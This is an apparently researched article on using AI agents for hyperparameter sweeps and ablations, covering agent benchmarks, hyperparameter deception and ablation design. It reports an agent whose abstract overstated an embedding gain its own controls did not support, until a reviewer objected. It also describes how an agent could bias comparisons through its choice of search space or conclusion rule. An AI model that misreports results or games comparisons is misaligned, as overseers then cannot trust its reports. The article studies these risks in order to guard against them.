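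The abstract restricts one analysis to "post-bugfix" runs, and the appendix lists four bugs:

- The evaluation loaded the wrong data splits, so 8,730 experiments were scored on contaminated test data.
- The program silently ignored the setting for the loss function.
- It always averaged the frames, even when the configuration asked for a learned weighting.
- The evaluation handled padding, the filler in short clips, differently from training.

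None of these bugs crashed a run, and the agents could repair only crashes. Humans debugged and fixed the silent misconfigurations. Li points out that the agents wrote specifications but could not verify that the code carried them out.

The accuracy figures aren't on the same scale either. Li gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project but 0.985 as the agents' best score after 50 post-fix runs. A best score after 50 runs can't be higher than the best score overall, so the two numbers must come from different evaluations, and Li doesn't explain the difference. The experiment counts are also puzzling, because the 3,003 experiments Li puts after the last fix and the 8,730 contaminated ones add up to more than the project's total.

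The 0.985 comes from the comparison with random search, which reached 0.965 after 50 runs. Even if those two scores are comparable, the agents had a head start, because their 50 runs came after about 7,500 earlier ones, while random search started from nothing. Li also shuffled the agents' post-fix runs, and the first 50 in random order reached 0.988 on average, slightly better than in the agents' actual order. Li explains that the agents had already filled this pool with good configurations. That is plausible, and it suggests that their advantage came from finding a good region, with little sign of skill in choosing the next run within it.

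Li ran 31 random configurations on a second collection of collision videos, and a different extractor performed best. V-JEPA 2, the best extractor in the first project, is therefore not the best for all collision videos.

### Agents and simpler methods on equal budgets

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a system built at Morgan Stanley with a simple loop like Karpathy's. The Morgan Stanley system, AlphaLab, first explores the data and reads earlier research. One agent then plans experiments, others run them, and a shared "playbook" records the lessons. Each system used GPT-5.2 and had 50 attempts at training a small language model within 20 minutes. AlphaLab reached 0.970 bits per byte and the simple loop 1.020, where lower is better.

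Hogan and colleagues then repeated AlphaLab's experimental phase, for five runs in total. The scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, and the worst run tied with the simple loop, which they ran only once. The repeats also undermine their finding that the playbook helps. AlphaLab scored 0.994 without it, which they count as a loss of 2.5%, but the five runs with it had the same mean score. Skipping the exploration phase gave 1.091, worse than all five runs, so exploration probably helped. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 made a bigger difference than any part of the system, improving the score to 0.758. AlphaLab and the simple loop had the same experiment budget, but AlphaLab's model fees were about three times as high.

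A cleaner test replaces the language model with a fixed rule and leaves everything else alone. *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (Loo and Braga-Neto, 2026) reports such a test for networks that approximate solutions to differential equations. Sixteen simulated laboratories each proposed a design in each of 20 rounds. In one version, a language model proposed and reviewed the designs. In the other, a particle-swarm rule generated the proposals, and votes followed accuracy. Both versions had the same training budget and seeds.

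The two versions were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy on all five problems, but the language-model version took two to four times as long. The language model produced different designs, mixing building blocks from several families in 99.8% of its decisions, partly because its instructions asked for diversity. Its networks were smaller than the rule-based ones on only two of the five problems, although Loo and Braga-Neto describe them as lean. The language model was the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is small enough to run on a desktop computer, so a frontier model might have done better.

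Ferreira and colleagues tested stronger models on Karpathy's own task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor and was run with three seeds. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Best bits per byte, mean ± standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30% of runs | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
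| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code freely | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |

The code-editing agent trailed TPE by 0.0002, which is less than a tenth of the variation between seeds. Ferreira and colleagues say the agent fell short, but a tie is a better description. The two methods also searched different spaces, which affects the comparison.

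The hybrid in the first row did best. On 30% of its runs, the language model received CMA-ES's proposal and the current position and shape of CMA-ES's cloud, and could override the proposal. CMA-ES then learned from every result. In one search with a smaller language model, that model chose 32% of the runs and produced 25% of the improvements, so its runs weren't especially productive. But the hybrid's results with that model varied much less between seeds than those of CMA-ES alone. When the same model chose 80% of the runs, the score worsened to 0.990.

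Yu and colleagues combined the two approaches differently, with a language model writing candidate training programs and a surrogate estimating which were worth running. On the autoresearch task, this reduced bits per byte by about 2.4 times as much as the language model did alone. Both hybrids suggest that a language model proposes good candidates but benefits from a statistical record of what has worked.

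### From MLE-bench to METR's 2026 results

These comparisons used models from early 2026 or smaller ones, and progress since then has been fast. Two benchmarks from late 2024 tested earlier agents. OpenAI's MLE-bench used 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and the best agent won at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them. METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. These agents found gains quickly but made poor use of extra time.

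METR also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites a METR study from July 2026 as evidence that agents now approach the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation tasks close to frontier work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's November 2026 evaluations of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

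A high score on a research-engineering task can come from good programming, good choices of experiment, or both. In delegated sweeps, the choice of experiment matters in its own right, because a well-programmed run can still waste the budget.

### TasteVal

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn, who had both worked on MLE-bench, published TasteVal, a benchmark that separates designing experiments from running them. A "Researcher" designs the experiments and interprets the results but isn't allowed to write or run experiment code. A fixed "Coder", Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports back. The Coder must not fill important gaps in the instructions or suggest what to try next, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

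The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. The exact tasks are secret, but in a published example that was not used, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor and 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees validation scores, but the final score comes from hidden test data.

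Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, many with recent experience at leading laboratories. The experts were paid to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's computing time to reach *s* / model's computing time to reach *s*

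Here *s* is the lower of the two final scores, and the expert or model that finished with that score is counted as taking the full 40 hours. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a model ends at a score that the expert passed after 4 hours, its multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and took geometric means, so that multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

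Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On these tasks, it needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best expert to reach the same score. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, but excluding that task from all scores barely changes the result. The comparison is also partly indirect. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn measure the multiplier against the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert it to human units, because a direct comparison would not count any improvement beyond the expert's best score.

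Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a given score. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before. But final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration.

More thinking between experiments may help as well. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 generate up to 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run, similar to the entries Jain and Linares required. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

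Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept the objection that TasteVal measures how well a model optimises a metric, which is only part of research. In its tasks, somebody else has chosen the problem, feedback is quick, and the validation data come from the same distribution as the test data. They tested the objection by hiding the metric and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The test also probably understates the models relative to people, because the experts had worked with the metric visible. Still, the results suggest that a clear score accounts for a good part of the models' efficiency.

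A language model sorted 540 of the AI submissions by novelty and found no component that was new to the literature. Most of those with a multiplier of at least 0.5 combined published techniques. The human submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a published part. The lack of invention may therefore be due as much to the tasks as to the models.

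### Good settings and good explanations

In the transcripts they reviewed, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. They usually made one change per experiment. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment.

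These habits do little harm if the aim is a high score. Suppose an agent in the dashcam example changes the learning rate, the loss function and the batch size together, and the mean rises from 124 to 128. If fresh seeds confirm the gain, the new classifier is better and the search has succeeded. But the new learning rate may have added six clips while the new loss function lost two. To find out, the agent would have to run configurations it expects to score worse, and it has no reason to do that under a rule that rewards only higher scores.

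The record of a search is also a poor substitute for those runs. A successful search soon concentrates on whatever looks promising. Li's agents, for example, used V-JEPA 2 in over half of all experiments. Other options get fewer trials, often early in the search when the other settings are worse, so their low scores may have little to do with the options themselves.

Accurately predicting results would be some evidence of understanding. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the validation scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. Such predictions could save many runs, but a model can predict that a familiar recipe will score well even if it can't identify which part matters.

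The bug in Li's loss setting shows that agents can attribute a good score to the wrong cause. Until people fixed the bug, the program ignored requests for focal loss. A configuration that specified focal loss could still move up the leaderboard, which would give the agents a reason to try it again.

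## How the search space can decide which method wins

Li's agents were looking for one good classifier, so they could neglect the losing options. Researchers also use sweeps to claim that one method beats another, and then they have to tune the losing method as carefully as the winning one. The usual procedure is to tune both methods and compare the best configuration of each.

Suppose the researcher in the dashcam example wants to know whether a new network beats the existing one, and the agent reports these mean scores:

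| Learning rate | Existing network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 119 | 122 |
| 0.001 | 124 | 121 |
| 0.01 | 117 | 118 |

If the sweep covers only 0.0001 and 0.01, the new network wins by 122 to 119. If it also covers 0.001, the existing network wins by 124 to 122. Even if all six means are exactly right, the ranking depends on which rows the sweep includes.

### Two grids, two conclusions

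Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this problem hyperparameter deception in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. Their main example compares three optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes each adjustment proportional to the gradient, the slope of the error. Heavy Ball adds momentum, so each step also includes a sum of earlier gradients in which older ones count for less. Adam is adaptive, meaning it scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients.

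In 2017 Ashia Wilson and colleagues argued that adaptive optimisers such as Adam offer little advantage. In one experiment, they trained the image-recognition network VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment with a grid of learning rates, leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD and Heavy Ball reached a higher test accuracy than Adam. When the grid also varied epsilon, one of those other settings, the three optimisers performed essentially equally.

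Epsilon (ε) appears in the denominator of Adam's step:

step = *α* *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

Here *α* is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. Epsilon (*ε*) prevents division by a number close to zero and is normally about 10⁻⁸, but Cooper and colleagues raised it as high as 10¹². At that size √*v* is negligible by comparison, and the step is almost exactly (*α*/*ε*) *m*, which is Heavy Ball with a rescaled learning rate. They say they were certain of the outcome before they ran the experiment.

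The second grid therefore shows that Adam has a setting that switches adaptive scaling off, not that adaptive scaling works as well as SGD. The narrower claim that Adam does worse on this task when epsilon is small fits both grids, and Cooper and colleagues note that narrower claims can help avoid deception.

More seeds wouldn't have helped. Each configuration had five runs, and the confidence intervals support the conclusion from each grid. A significance test estimates whether chance could explain the difference between the configurations tried, but it can't show how other configurations would have performed.

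Their second example needs no unusual setting. They trained a small language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov, a variant of momentum. Nesterov won on a grid with learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball won on a grid of 10, 20, 30 and 40, which leaves out five of those values. Removing values can't improve Heavy Ball's best score, so unless differences between seeds explain the change, Nesterov must have lost its best learning rate.

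### The demon

Cooper and colleagues turn these examples into a theory of how people draw conclusions from sweeps. It has three parts:

- A log records every choice and measurement in one search, including the code, the seed and the running time, so that somebody else could repeat the search exactly.
- A search procedure combines a search method, such as random search, with a training algorithm, a model and data. It has settings of its own, such as the spacing of a grid or the distribution from which random search draws. They call these hyper-hyperparameters, and they determine the search space.
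- A function *F* takes a set of logs and returns the conclusions that a reader draws from them. A common choice of *F* is to compare the best run of each method.

They then imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, who wants to mislead the reader. The demon can run any permitted search with any permitted settings and any seed, erase logs, and stop at any time. It then hands over the remaining logs, and the reader applies *F* to them. The demon has a limited computing budget, *t*, and can't forge a result or control the random number generator, so it has to run a seed to learn its result. The demon represents the worst case of choices that honest researchers make arbitrarily.

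The symbol ◇ₜ*p*, read as "*p* is possible within *t*", means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to make *p* true and takes at most *t* on average. *Bp* means that the reader concludes *p* from the logs. The reader never concludes both *p* and its opposite from the same logs, but may conclude nothing.

Suppose a sweep of 15 runs favours the worse method one time in twenty by luck. A demon that wants the reader to believe in that method can repeat the sweep with new seeds, erase the failures and stop at the first success. This takes 300 runs on average, and a demon limited to 300 runs succeeds about 64% of the time.

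A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception within *t* if, for every claim *p*,

not (◇ₜ*Bp* and ◇ₜ*B*¬*p*)

where ¬*p* means "not *p*". In words, no demon with budget *t* could lead the reader to *p* if a demon with the same budget could have led the reader to the opposite. The two CIFAR-10 grids break this rule.

### Defended conclusions

Any reader becomes safe by accepting *p* only if the logs support it and no demon with budget *t* could have produced logs that would lead an ordinary reader to ¬*p*. Demons cannot lead this defended reader to both *p* and ¬*p*, because the reader accepts *p* only if no demon can lead an ordinary reader to ¬*p* within *t*, and a demon that led the defended reader to ¬*p* would have done exactly that.

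The difficulty is that a researcher usually can't work out everything a demon could do. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a version for random search that a researcher can actually run:

1. Draw *K* × *R* configurations at random and run them all.
2. Split the runs into *R* groups of *K*.
3. Apply the ordinary rule, such as comparing the best runs, to each group separately.
4. Accept a conclusion only if all *R* groups agree. Otherwise conclude nothing.

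If a demon can get a misleading result from one group half the time, it gets ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. The guarantee also needs a limit on the demon's choice of distribution. No set of configurations may be more than *e*^*γ* times as probable under one permitted distribution as under another. If so, the procedure is safe when

*R* ≥ √(*t* *e*^(*γK*) / *K*)

with *t* counted in runs. For fixed *K* and *γ*, a demon with four times the budget requires only twice as many groups, so an honest researcher can defend against somebody with far more computing power.

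The limit on the distributions is much more demanding. For a demon with 10,000 runs and groups of ten, the formula gives 51 groups, or 510 runs, if one permitted distribution can make a set of configurations at most 10% more probable than another can. If it can make them up to twice as probable, the formula gives 1,012 groups, or 10,120 runs, which is more than the demon has. The formula is conservative, since the inequality in the proof already holds with 14 and 573 groups respectively, but the number of runs needed still rises steeply.

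The theorem doesn't cover the Adam example. One search keeps epsilon at its default and the other allows very large values, so some configurations are possible in only one of them, and no finite *γ* describes the difference. The theorem is useful only once the researcher has agreed on roughly the right search space.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version of the defence on the claim that the non-adaptive optimiser performs better than Adam. They first tried powers of ten for epsilon from 10⁻¹² to 10¹², with one run each, and repeatedly narrowed the range towards the best results until 10¹⁰ to 10¹² remained. They then ran 200 random configurations of each optimiser. They drew 11 of the 200 comparisons at random, took a majority vote instead of requiring all groups to agree, and repeated this 10,000 times.

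| Comparison | Votes against the claim | Conclusion if 75% must agree | If 80% must agree | If 90% must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 78.8% | Claim rejected | None | None |
| Heavy Ball and Adam | 83.2% | Claim rejected | Claim rejected | None |

A stricter reader concludes nothing, which seems right for optimisers that perform so similarly. But the published logs give reasons to doubt even the rejections. Each comparison is between one run of Adam and one run of its rival, so the votes measure which optimiser wins in a typical run, whereas the original dispute was about the best configuration of each. The order is reversed when only the best runs are compared, with Heavy Ball at 92.44%, SGD at 92.33% and Adam at 92.14%, although these gaps are small enough to be luck.

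The search spaces also differed. For Adam, the ratio *α*/*ε*, which acts as its learning rate when *ε* is very large, stayed between 0.5 and 0.7, a range already known to work well. Heavy Ball's learning rate ranged from about 0 to 1, and its momentum from about 0.5 to 1. Roughly a third of the Heavy Ball runs ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while every Adam run exceeded 91%. Cooper and colleagues attribute the failures to unlucky seeds, but most of the failed runs combined a high learning rate with high momentum. A narrower range for Heavy Ball would probably have changed the votes.

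Even a perfect defence would guarantee only consistency. Cooper and colleagues state that their method offers no guarantee about which algorithm is really better. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) explains that researchers could accept either CIFAR-10 grid on its own, or neither, but not both. If everybody agreed to keep epsilon at its default, they would all conclude that SGD wins, but they might still be wrong about what Adam can do.

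### When an agent chooses the search space

The demon's powers are a useful checklist for delegated sweeps. An agent can use the same powers without intending to mislead anyone. For example, it may try more settings for the method it was asked to improve, or restart a comparison after a disappointing result because it suspects a fault.

| Demon's power | Rule that removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
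| Choose the search space | The human fixes the range and distribution of every setting, for every method | The human's ranges may favour one method |
| Choose the seeds | Software assigns them from a list drawn up in advance | A few seeds may favour one method by luck |
| Erase logs | A separate service records every run | A reader may look only at the best runs |
| Stop when the result is convenient | The protocol fixes the number of runs for each method | An agent that picks its own configurations may still search one method more cleverly |

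A complete log, like the one in Shin's protocol, removes only the third power. An agent that chooses its own ranges can record every run honestly and still reach whichever conclusion those ranges favour. The log at least lets a reader see which ranges the agent tried.

An agent may also have powers that the demon lacks, and the defence against the demon doesn't protect against them. In the theory, *F* is fixed and every log is accurate. In practice, if the protocol contains no rule for drawing the conclusion, the agent can pick one after seeing the results. If the agent writes the training code, a log may misdescribe a run, as with the loss setting that Li's program ignored.

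A researcher also can't apply defended random search to an agent's ordinary log. The method splits runs into groups, which works because random draws are interchangeable. An agent's fortieth run depends on the previous 39, so its runs don't form independent groups.

A protocol can avoid this problem by separating exploration from comparison. The agent explores each method with the same budget and proposes ranges. The human then approves the ranges, and ordinary software draws the configurations and seeds for the final comparison. Cooper and colleagues recommend ranges wide enough to include values at which performance starts to fall. If a method's best value lies at the edge of its range, the range may be too narrow.

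### Equal tuning budgets

Whether two methods get equal treatment depends on what the researcher counts, such as training runs or training time. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with 50 random configurations each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better on average with fewer than about ten configurations, while a neural network did better with more. A training run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, on different hardware, so equal numbers of runs gave the network 25 times as much training time.

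Giving each method the same number of runs may also be unfair, because the search spaces differ. People know from years of experience which settings suit a popular method, so its search space contains fewer bad options. Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair. An agent probably gives well-known methods a similar advantage, because its training text contains more advice about them.

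*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by defining an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, both of which its inventors should ideally specify. Adam with a fixed epsilon and Adam with a tuned epsilon are then two different optimisers, so SGD can beat one and tie with the other without contradiction. In the paper's tests on nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable option, even with large budgets, though tuning more of the settings became more worthwhile as the budget grew.

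According to Dodge and colleagues, when tuning budgets are unequal, a win by the method with the smaller budget stands, because more tuning would only help it, while a win by the other method may be due to its extra tuning. A protocol for testing an agent's new method should therefore give the old method at least as many runs as the new one received, including the runs the agent used during development.

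### Expected validation performance

A single budget still gives only one comparison. To show how the ranking changes with the budget, Dodge and colleagues estimate the best validation score that a researcher could expect from *n* random configurations, using the *B* configurations already run. This is called expected validation performance. If the scores in rising order are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on up to *v*_*B*, the estimate is

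Σ *v*ᵢ [(*i*/*B*)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)^*n*]

The bracketed term is the probability that the score in position *i* is the highest of *n* scores drawn at random from the list with replacement.

Suppose four random configurations of a steady dashcam classifier get 118, 119, 120 and 121 clips right, and four of a more variable one get 106, 112, 118 and 126. For *n* = 2, the four bracketed terms are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16.

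| Configurations tried | Steady classifier | Temperamental classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119.5 | 115.5 |
| 2 | 120.1 | 119.6 |
| 3 | 120.4 | 121.8 |
| 4 | 120.6 | 123.1 |

The steady classifier is the better choice for someone who can do only one or two runs, and the more variable one is better for someone who can do three. Reporting only the best scores, 121 and 126, would not show this.

Many published comparisons depend on the budget in this way. Dodge and colleagues re-examined a finding that freezing the weights of ELMo, a pretrained language model, works better than continuing to train them when adapting it to a new task. On their task, freezing won with budgets between about six hours and one day. With ten days, further training won, and with less than two hours, simple word vectors beat both. Readers rarely had the information to notice such reversals. Of 50 papers from a 2018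 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of configurations tried and 8% the limits of the search. An agent's complete log would contain all three.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula underestimates the expected maximum on average, and proposed an unbiased version that never draws the same run twice. In the dashcam example, this version gives 120.3 and 121.0 for two configurations, so the temperamental classifier already wins. The paper also found that a common method of calculating 95% confidence intervals by resampling the observed runs captured the true value only about 70% of the time once *n* reached 20.

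Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that bias is only one kind of error. The unbiased formula's estimates vary more between samples because they depend more on the highest scores. They took 100 runs each of two text classifiers, repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30, and counted how often each formula picked the wrong classifier. The unbiased formula was wrong most often, so they recommend the original. With all 100 runs, the estimates were very similar. A protocol can avoid most of the problem by naming the formula in advance and requiring many more configurations than the largest budget to be reported.

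All these formulas assume independent random draws, so a researcher can calculate such a curve from a random comparison of the kind described above, but not from an agent's adaptive search, where earlier results guide later runs.

### Mapping the whole search space

Cooper and colleagues needed only one favourable region of the search space to contradict the claim that SGD beats Adam. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, object that such a counterexample is little evidence of how the optimisers compare in general. They borrow multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats a study under every reasonable combination of choices. Machine learning has too many combinations to run them all, so they fit a surrogate model, as in Bayesian optimisation. But they choose each new run to reduce uncertainty across the whole space, whereas an ordinary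 search would concentrate on the best scores.

Bell and colleagues repeated the VGG and CIFAR-10 comparison at 96 settings of the learning rate and epsilon. SGD with momentum won across a wide band of learning rates, and Adam won outside it. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two optimisers, and epsilon explained almost none. They conclude, contrary to the earlier work, that the learning rate decides which optimiser wins.

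Their search space helps explain the disagreement, because it stops at an epsilon of 10⁻⁴. The values that made Adam behave like Heavy Ball were at least 10¹⁰, so they couldn't have found the effect. They also gave both optimisers the same learning rate at each point, although a good learning rate for one may be poor for the other. Their comparison shows which optimiser does better at a given learning rate, while Cooper and colleagues compared each optimiser at its best.

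The method was more successful at reconciling conflicting results about batch size. Some researchers had found that large batches make a network perform worse on new data, and others that a higher learning rate corrects this. Bell and colleagues varied both settings together, across three networks and three datasets. On two of the datasets, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. On the third, no network learned anything useful. An agent that varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate could easily have concluded that large batches themselves reduce accuracy.

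Bell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to choose the search space, but argue that stating a range is more principled than picking single points because it exposes the researcher's assumptions to criticism. They also suggest registering the whole multiverse before the first run. Running a registered multiverse would suit an agent well, since the work is repetitive and the human can fix the boundaries in advance. All their experiments took 1,138 GPU hours and cost about $775.

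## What an ablation can show about causes

Even a fair comparison between two methods doesn't show why one did better, because a new method usually differs from the old one in several ways. Ablations can separate these differences. Each ablation is a small edit to a working program, so an agent can run dozens overnight. But the resulting scores support a causal claim only under certain assumptions.

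### From a lower score to a cause

Suppose the dashcam mean falls from 124 to 120 clips when the researcher replaces focal loss with an ordinary loss. The researcher can conclude that focal loss causes a gain of four clips if:

- the two versions differ in nothing but the loss function;
- the difference is too large to be luck;
- the settings suit both versions equally well;
- the ordinary loss is the right thing to compare with.

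Even then, the result may not carry over to other data. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to Sakana AI's AI Scientist systems. They used a development version of it to study an unusual way of training neural networks. Widening the network's activation functions was critical for recognising handwritten digits, but centring the error signals became much more important on the CIFAR-10 pictures.

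### Parts that overlap

Suppose a baseline scores 70, and a researcher adds two components, A and B:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 74 |
| With A | 74 | 75 |

Most ablation tables start from the full system and remove one part at a time. Here, A and B together add 5 points, but removing either one alone lowers the score by only 1 point, so a reader might wrongly conclude that neither part matters much.

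The explanation is that A adds 4 points to the baseline but only 1 point to a system that already has B. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects the interaction:

interaction = (75 − 74) − (74 − 70) = −3

A negative interaction often means that two parts do the same job. In the dashcam example, showing the classifier difficult clips more often has much the same effect as focal loss, so once the researcher has done one, adding the other helps little.

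Adding the parts one at a time is no better, because whichever part comes first gets credit for 4 points and the other for 1. Averaging over both orders gives each part 2.5 points. These shares add up to 5, but adding or removing a part doesn't change the result by 2.5 points in any of the four systems.

Parts can also depend on each other. If the baseline, A alone and B alone all scored 70, and A and B together scored 75, removing either part would lower the score by 5 points. The two drops would add up to 10 points, twice the full system's gain over the baseline. A reader can often spot an interaction by comparing the sum of the drops with that gain.

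A researcher can measure interactions properly by running a full factorial design, which tests every combination of parts. With *k* parts, that makes 2^*k* configurations.

| Parts | Full system, baseline and single removals | Full factorial | Full factorial with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 configurations | 4 configurations | 20 runs |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 7 | 32 | 160 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

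At five minutes a run, an agent could finish the factorial for five parts in about 13 hours, but ten parts would take almost 18 days. Each extra run helps to estimate the average effect of every part. With three parts and five seeds, the researcher compares 20 runs that include A with 20 that don't, instead of five with five.

A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only some of the combinations, but it can make an interaction between parts look like the effect of another part. Suppose a third part, C, does nothing, and the researcher tests A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. The scores are 74, 74, 70 and 75. The two systems with C average 72.5 and the two without it average 74, so C appears to lower the score by 1.5 points, even though the difference comes entirely from the overlap between A and B.

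Some combinations of parts make no sense. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new data representation and a training objective that uses it. The representation may not improve the score on its own, and the objective is meaningless without it. The system graphs which parts depend on which others, then tests each part against a version that contains everything that part needs. It checks a part like the representation by whether it provides the required property, and it tests parts that work only in combination as a group.

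One task was to speed up a program that renders images. The first part of the solution built a search tree, and the second chose the size of its leaves. The program took 16.9 seconds with only the first part and 0.17 seconds with both. An agent that kept only changes with an immediate gain would have discarded the tree.

DAGLoop averaged 0.646 on 36 optimisation and model-building tasks, against 0.583 for a standard agent using the same language model. It won 19 tasks, tied seven and lost ten. Wang and colleagues report one selected result per task for their system, which may overstate its performance. They also tested the workflow as a whole, so the comparison can't show that the graph produced the gain.

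### Settings that suit only the full system

By the time of the ablation, somebody has usually tuned the full system, and the ablated version inherits its settings. Suppose A is a normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers inside a network and keeps training stable at high learning rates:

| Learning rate | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 123 | 122 |
| 0.01 | 126 | 114 |

The full system scores highest, at 126 clips, with a learning rate of 0.01. If the agent removes A and changes nothing else, the score falls by 12 clips. If it also retunes the learning rate, the score falls by only four, to 122. The 12-clip drop measures the damage from deleting A from the finished system, while the four-clip drop measures the advantage of having A available from the start. Researchers usually want to claim that advantage, but they often measure the damage from deletion instead.

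Retuning multiplies the compute required, because every ablation, like every rival method, needs its own sweep with the same budget as the full system's. The best configurations from those sweeps then need fresh seeds for the final comparison.

During a search, the bias works in the other direction, because the existing settings suit the old program and put a new part at a disadvantage. Lange and colleagues had several agents improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. OpenAI's Codex followed the written instructions strictly and never tuned the hyperparameters after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress. It may have rejected some ideas that would have worked with a different learning rate.

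### What else changes with the part

Removing a layer also removes its weights, so the smaller network may do worse because it is smaller. The smaller network also trains faster, so it gets more updates within a fixed time limit. If a layer makes each update take 20% longer, the full network gets 17% fewer updates, and the ablation measures the layer's benefit minus what the full network loses from having fewer updates. Giving both networks the same number of updates avoids this second problem.

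A good control therefore keeps the part's size and computing requirements but destroys what supposedly makes it work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a study in which an agent ran such a control and then ignored the result. The agent claimed that adding embeddings, lists of numbers that represent content, had improved its predictions. But the two kinds of control it had planned, shuffled embeddings and other random seeds, changed the results as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule beforehand for qualifying its claim in such a case, but it didn't apply the rule in the abstract. A reviewer reran the code, got identical numbers and objected to the interpretation. The agent then conceded that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

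Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, offers a rule for choosing such controls. The researcher lists the possible explanations *h*, gives each a probability *p*(*h*), and predicts the score *m*ₕ(*e*) that each implies for every possible test *e*. The best test is the one whose predictions vary most:

*V*(*e*) = Σ *p*(*h*) (*m*ₕ(*e*) − *μ*(*e*))²

where *μ*(*e*) is the average prediction, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose a new layer raises the dashcam mean from 124 to 128, either because it tracks motion or because it adds weights, and both explanations are equally likely. If the researcher removes the layer, both predict 124, so *V* = 0 and the test is useless for telling them apart. If the researcher swaps in an ordinary layer of the same size, the motion explanation predicts 124 and the size explanation 128, so *V* = 4.

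Guo tried the rule on small digit classifiers with planted shortcuts. After one test, the rule identified the hidden explanation 89% of the time, compared with 62% for a rule that picked the test with the highest expected score. An agent trained to raise scores may therefore be poor at choosing ablations. Guo's experiment was easier than real research in one respect, because the list of explanations always included the right one, which a real researcher would have to think of first.

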